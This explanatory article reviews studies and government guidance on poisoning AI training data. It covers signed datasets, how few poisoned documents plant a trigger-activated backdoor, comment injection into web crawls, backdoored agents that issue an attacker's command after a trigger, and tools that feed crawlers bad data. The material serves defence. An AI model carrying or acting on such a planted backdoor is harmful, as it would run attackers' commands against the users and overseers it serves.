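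NSA and its partners recommend that the developer sign the dataset when it arrives and store it in an append-only database, where people can add entries but not alter old ones. Anyone who makes a lasting change to an item, such as cropping an image, should save the result as a new entry, document the change and sign it. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

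If each file is signed and logged, an insider can't quietly replace one. They can still add a bad file under their own name, and a reviewer who sees a valid signature may not look any further. The record would mostly help investigators find out afterwards who added a file and which models trained on it. Requiring a second person to approve changes would make the attack harder, at least for someone acting alone.

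### What governments recommend

NSA and its partners cite the poisoning study and adopt nearly all of its short-term remedies:

| Kind of dataset | Carlini and colleagues | NSA and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| List of addresses | Publish hashes and check them at download | The same, plus periodic re-checks and certification |
| Snapshot of a wiki | Random order or a waiting period | The same, and clients should use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |
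| General web crawl | Clients could require agreement between sites | Clients should require agreement between sites |

They call LAION a "curator" and Wikipedia a "collector", so when they tell curators to publish hashes, they mean the people who publish lists, such as LAION. Carlini and colleagues use different terms, calling LAION a maintainer and Wikipedia a curator.

Periodic re-checks are a sensible addition, but doing them properly takes a lot of work. The maintainer would download the listed content again from time to time and remove or review anything that had changed. In a list like CC-3M, where most of the images still online had changed within five years, people would have far too many changes to review, and removing all the changed images would lose as much data as the hash check does. It would take less work to look up the domains regularly and drop any that have expired, ideally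 before anyone else buys them. Clients who downloaded an older version of the list would still have the old entries.

NSA and its partners want curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. Nobody can know this about a dataset of five billion images. LAION could have signed such a statement in good faith in 2022, a year and a half before Thiel reported the illegal material in its lists. A certificate that listed the checks the maintainer ran and their dates would be more informative. The agencies ask for something similar elsewhere in the guidance, where they want curators and model developers to provide evidence that their filters work.

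The agencies concede that web crawls have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. Their main advice is to require agreement between sites, which Carlini and colleagues had offered as an untested idea. The agencies also advise developers to avoid crawled data they cannot vet. That is probably more realistic for most small developers, and it implies relying on a larger organisation's filtering.

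In the March 2026 guidance, NCSC-NZ and the other agencies also recommend keeping outside data on isolated systems, scanning them automatically for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and moving them to internal systems only after they pass. Isolation is a good defence against malware hidden in a file, but it protects against poisoning only as well as the scan detects it, and the agencies warn that poisoned data can be hard to find in a large dataset. They also suggest training several models on different subsets of the data and investigating any whose outputs differ from the rest. They admit that this may cost too much for lower-risk uses, and a foundation model developer could probably afford it only with small test models.

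The agencies also write that earlier joint reporting "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data" and link to the 2025 guidance. That guidance calls poisoning a viable threat and describes how attackers could do it, but names no actual case. The Pliny example from IAPS is better evidence that people have started trying to poison training data.

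## Judging how much poison survives and whether it matters

Developers who train on web data cannot keep out every bad page, so they need to ask whether bad content gets into the training data, whether it changes the model, and whether the change survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Carlini and colleagues mainly answered the first question in 2023. Their OpenCLIP experiment partly answered the second for image models, and they left the third open.

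Some of them later worked on the other two. Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote the first test of persistence in 2024. Carlini also co-wrote a 2025 study of how many documents an attacker needs and, with Matthew Jagielski, a 2026 study of AI agents. Thomas did not co-write any of these.

### The first test of persistence

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of which were poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, first by fine-tuning them on good example answers and then by training them on pairs of better and worse answers.

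They tested four behaviours in separate models. Three needed a trigger phrase: producing gibberish, repeating the private text in a prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, favouring one product over another or stating a false fact, needed no trigger and could therefore affect any user. All the behaviours except complying with harmful requests survived. With the trigger present, poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. Without it, their output was indistinguishable from a clean model's by the same measure, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

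Safety training removed the harmful compliance, but the trigger still often made the model's answers incoherent. The researchers suspect that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour properly, so this result may not hold for stronger models.

Gibberish also survived at a much lower dose, 0.001% of the tokens. The other behaviours were too expensive to test at several doses.

Zhang and colleagues argue that poisoning 0.1% of the training data is realistic, citing a 2023 estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they sampled from, and 6.5% of 4.3% is about 0.28% (they give 0.27%). This overstates what an attacker could do, because the 6.5% is the chance of success per edit, not a share of the text. To poison 0.1% of the training data through Wikipedia alone, an attacker would have to replace the full text of about 36% of articles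 in about a day. The gibberish attack at 0.001% would require replacing about 0.4% of articles, which is still a lot of vandalism for one day.

### Why the number matters more than the share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack using 250 poisoned documents worked on models of every size they tested, though it failed with 100. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. If attackers had needed to poison a fixed share of the data, they would have needed more documents as datasets grew, which would have made the largest models the safest.

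The poisoned share of a dataset is n·ℓ/D, where n is the number of poisoned documents, ℓ is their average length in tokens and D is the size of the dataset in tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 250 × 1,680 / 260 billion, or 0.00016%, of the largest model's data. The same number made up 0.0035% of the standard amount of data for a 600-million-parameter model, a share more than 20 times as high, but had much the same effect. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest dataset would have to plant about 155,000 documents of this length instead of 250.

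The earlier gibberish result fits this well. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues succeeded with about 420,000 and failed with about 168,000.

The evidence covers only simple behaviours attached to a trigger. Besides training models to produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests. In the Llama test, the number of poisoned examples remained the main factor in the attack's success when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

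They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, so for now the finding that 250 documents are enough has been shown only for raw models. Further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor. The 2026 agent study nevertheless cites their paper as evidence that such behaviour survives post-training.

Developers should measure the number of poisoned documents that remain, not just the percentage, because a dataset that is 99.999% clean can still contain a few hundred coordinated ones. Spot checks are unlikely to find them. Someone who inspects a random 0.01% of the documents has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned ones. Imperfect filters are still useful. If a filter catches nine in ten poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant about 2,500 to get 250 through.

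### What gets past the filters

Developers discard most of what they crawl before training, and the studies above add the poison after that step. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for ignoring this filtering and for focusing on Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset.

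The criticism about filtering is the stronger one. If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, Wikipedia's small share of the training data offers little protection. Developers also often give Wikipedia extra weight in training.

Graf and colleagues studied a different way in: comments that outsiders leave on other people's web pages. They compare this to online propaganda, and cite a 2015 paper by Thomas on deceptive advertising as background. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead they took 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive, replaced existing comments with short test texts, and ran the pages through the software that prepared Dolma 3. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

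P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Their introduction gives 0.15% instead. The last factor combines three filters. Rules about length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality score passed 47.1% of the remaining pages.

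The 0.13% is the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data. It is not a share of the tokens, and it is unrelated to the 0.1% dose in the training experiments. An attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that amount.

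The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, although many sites require a login or remove spam. But a real attacker would skip pages without comments and need far fewer attempts.

A bigger problem with combining it with the 250-document threshold is that the test comments were much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used. The comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in those documents. Nobody has measured how many short comments it takes to plant a backdoor.

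Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they turned out not to give an attacker a way to poison Common Crawl. A page normally loads its ads with a script after it opens, and Common Crawl saves the page before any scripts run, when the advertising slots are still empty. A developer whose own crawler runs scripts would need to check separately whether ads can poison the data it collects.

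To test whether comments would affect a model once included in its training data, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of tokens, the largest model's preference for the favoured company was 19.0 percentage points higher than a clean model's. After instruction tuning, the difference was 2.6 points, and it was 2.3 points with a hundredth as much poison, so the remaining effect barely depended on the amount. That effect could easily be noise, because the test had only 20 items for each of three pairs of companies.

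They propose that developers strip out comments or filter them separately from the main text. Developers could also filter by provenance, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They could also compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier. None of these defences has been tested yet. The first would probably work against this attack, but would also lose good discussions. Comparing crawls would flag every honest new comment too, so it is better used to select text for closer inspection than to delete it.

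Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In one test, rewriting removed gibberish and similar poison but kept about two-thirds of the false or biased claims.

### Agents, and a disagreement about model size

A backdoored agent, which is a model that can act on a computer, could do more damage than a chatbot that prints gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In their main tests, 0.1% of the tokens were poison that taught the model to issue an attacker's command after a trigger. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, in three stages that ended with reinforcement learning on practice tasks.

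The backdoor survived. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued it on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string hidden in other material. On comparable prompts without a trigger, poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Their benchmark scores before post-training were within a point of the clean models' scores.

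The 0.1% dose is about 500,000 documents, and the researchers report that a different style of poison cut the 92.7% to 3.2%. When they used just 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That was a single run, and a run with twenty times as many documents produced only 0.8%, so neither figure is precise.

Still, the 2,500 documents contained slightly more tokens than the 250 that reliably produced gibberish in raw models. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends on the behaviour, and probably also on how much later training the behaviour has to survive.

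The studies disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable after post-training:

| Study and measure, at 0.1% poison | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues: shift towards the favoured company | 7.4 points (65 million parameters) | 2.6 points (1.3 billion) |
| Hu and colleagues: command issued, ordinary trigger | 13.1% (0.6 billion) | 92.7% (4 billion) |
| Hu and colleagues: command issued, rare trigger | 2.1% (0.6 billion) | 10.5% (4 billion) |

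Dilution does not explain the difference. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more data at the same share of poison, so their largest model was trained on the most poison and still lost most of the effect.

A more likely explanation is that clean post-training data contains many ordinary questions, which can correct a general bias, but never contains the trigger. This explanation is incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues found that biased preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They found that larger models were more vulnerable only to poisoning that makes a model repeat private text. All these models are small by current standards, so it would be unwise to assume that size protects a frontier model.

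Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should also check an agent's actions before it carries them out, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. These checks work even if no one finds the poison.

### Damage to general quality

Bad data can also make a model worse at everything, without any trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage grows with the share of poison, ε. They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on data mixed with gibberish or unexpected French, and compared each with a clean model of the same size:

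Δ(ε) = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

P is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts clean text, and C is a constant. The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by cleaning the data. If the share of poison falls to a tenth of its original level, the damage falls to a hundredth when a = 2, to a tenth when a = 1, and only to about a third when a = 0.5.

Simple theory predicts a = 2. A little poison moves the model's best settings by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of the training loss, where the loss is nearly flat, so the damage grows with the square of that distance. The researchers prove that this holds whenever the loss is smooth and curves upward in every direction from the minimum. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

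Their explanation is that models learn much of what they know from rare examples. Suppose training limits the influence of extreme examples at some cutoff τ. Raising the cutoff loses less of the clean signal, with an error of about τ^(−β), but lets in more poison, with an effect of about ε·τ^γ. The exponents β and γ describe how quickly each changes with τ. The two balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the damage then grows as ε^(2β/(β+γ)), an exponent below 2.

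Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified model exactly and found that the exponent depends on the amount of data per parameter. In one typical setting, the exponent is 1 when data are plentiful and 0.5 when they are scarce. With scarce data, a poisoned example may have almost no clean examples to outweigh it. They present the link from this model to real language models as a hypothesis.

These results are consistent with the finding about 250 documents because they concern a different kind of harm. General quality depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, while whether a simple backdoor works depends mostly on the number of poisoned documents. A developer therefore can't use good quality scores as evidence that there is no backdoor.

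### Website operators who feed crawlers bad data

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited the weaknesses they described. By 2026, some website operators were openly feeding bad data to AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the CISPA research centre in Germany, traced the output of several tools for doing this. One, Poison Fountain, is a service released in December 2025 that generates normal-looking text and code with deliberate errors. Others, such as Nepenthes, are tarpits that trap crawlers in endless generated pages to waste their time.

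This does not contradict the 2023 finding, which concerned image datasets and domains that had changed hands. These operators put bad data on sites they already control, so they don't need an expired domain or a well-timed edit, and a hash check would not stop them.

Some poison has reached Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues checked eight web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and found 564 distinct generated documents from three of them in the crawls of January to June 2026. Of these, 495 came from a Nepenthes site, 55 from a tarpit on a blogger's website, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three addresses. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. FineWeb's crawls ended before Poison Fountain existed.

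The filters they tested did not detect the errors. In a sample of Poison Fountain's output, 68% of documents contained at least one defect, such as a made-up fact or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of its code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, a public code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The pass rate for its text ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% across three sets of filters, which removed text because of its format, not its mistakes. The code result matters only if someone puts the code in public repositories, since StarCoder2 is not trained on web crawls.

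Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this material, so nobody has measured its effect. The documents they found in Common Crawl are probably far too few to reduce a model's general quality. The 250-document threshold doesn't apply, because it comes from documents that all teach the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's errors vary. But AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers collect, so the total number of poisoned documents could be much larger.

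Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, so a developer cannot block its output with a list of known fingerprints. Blocking known sources is easier, at least for the three addresses found in Common Crawl, because people had already publicly identified them.
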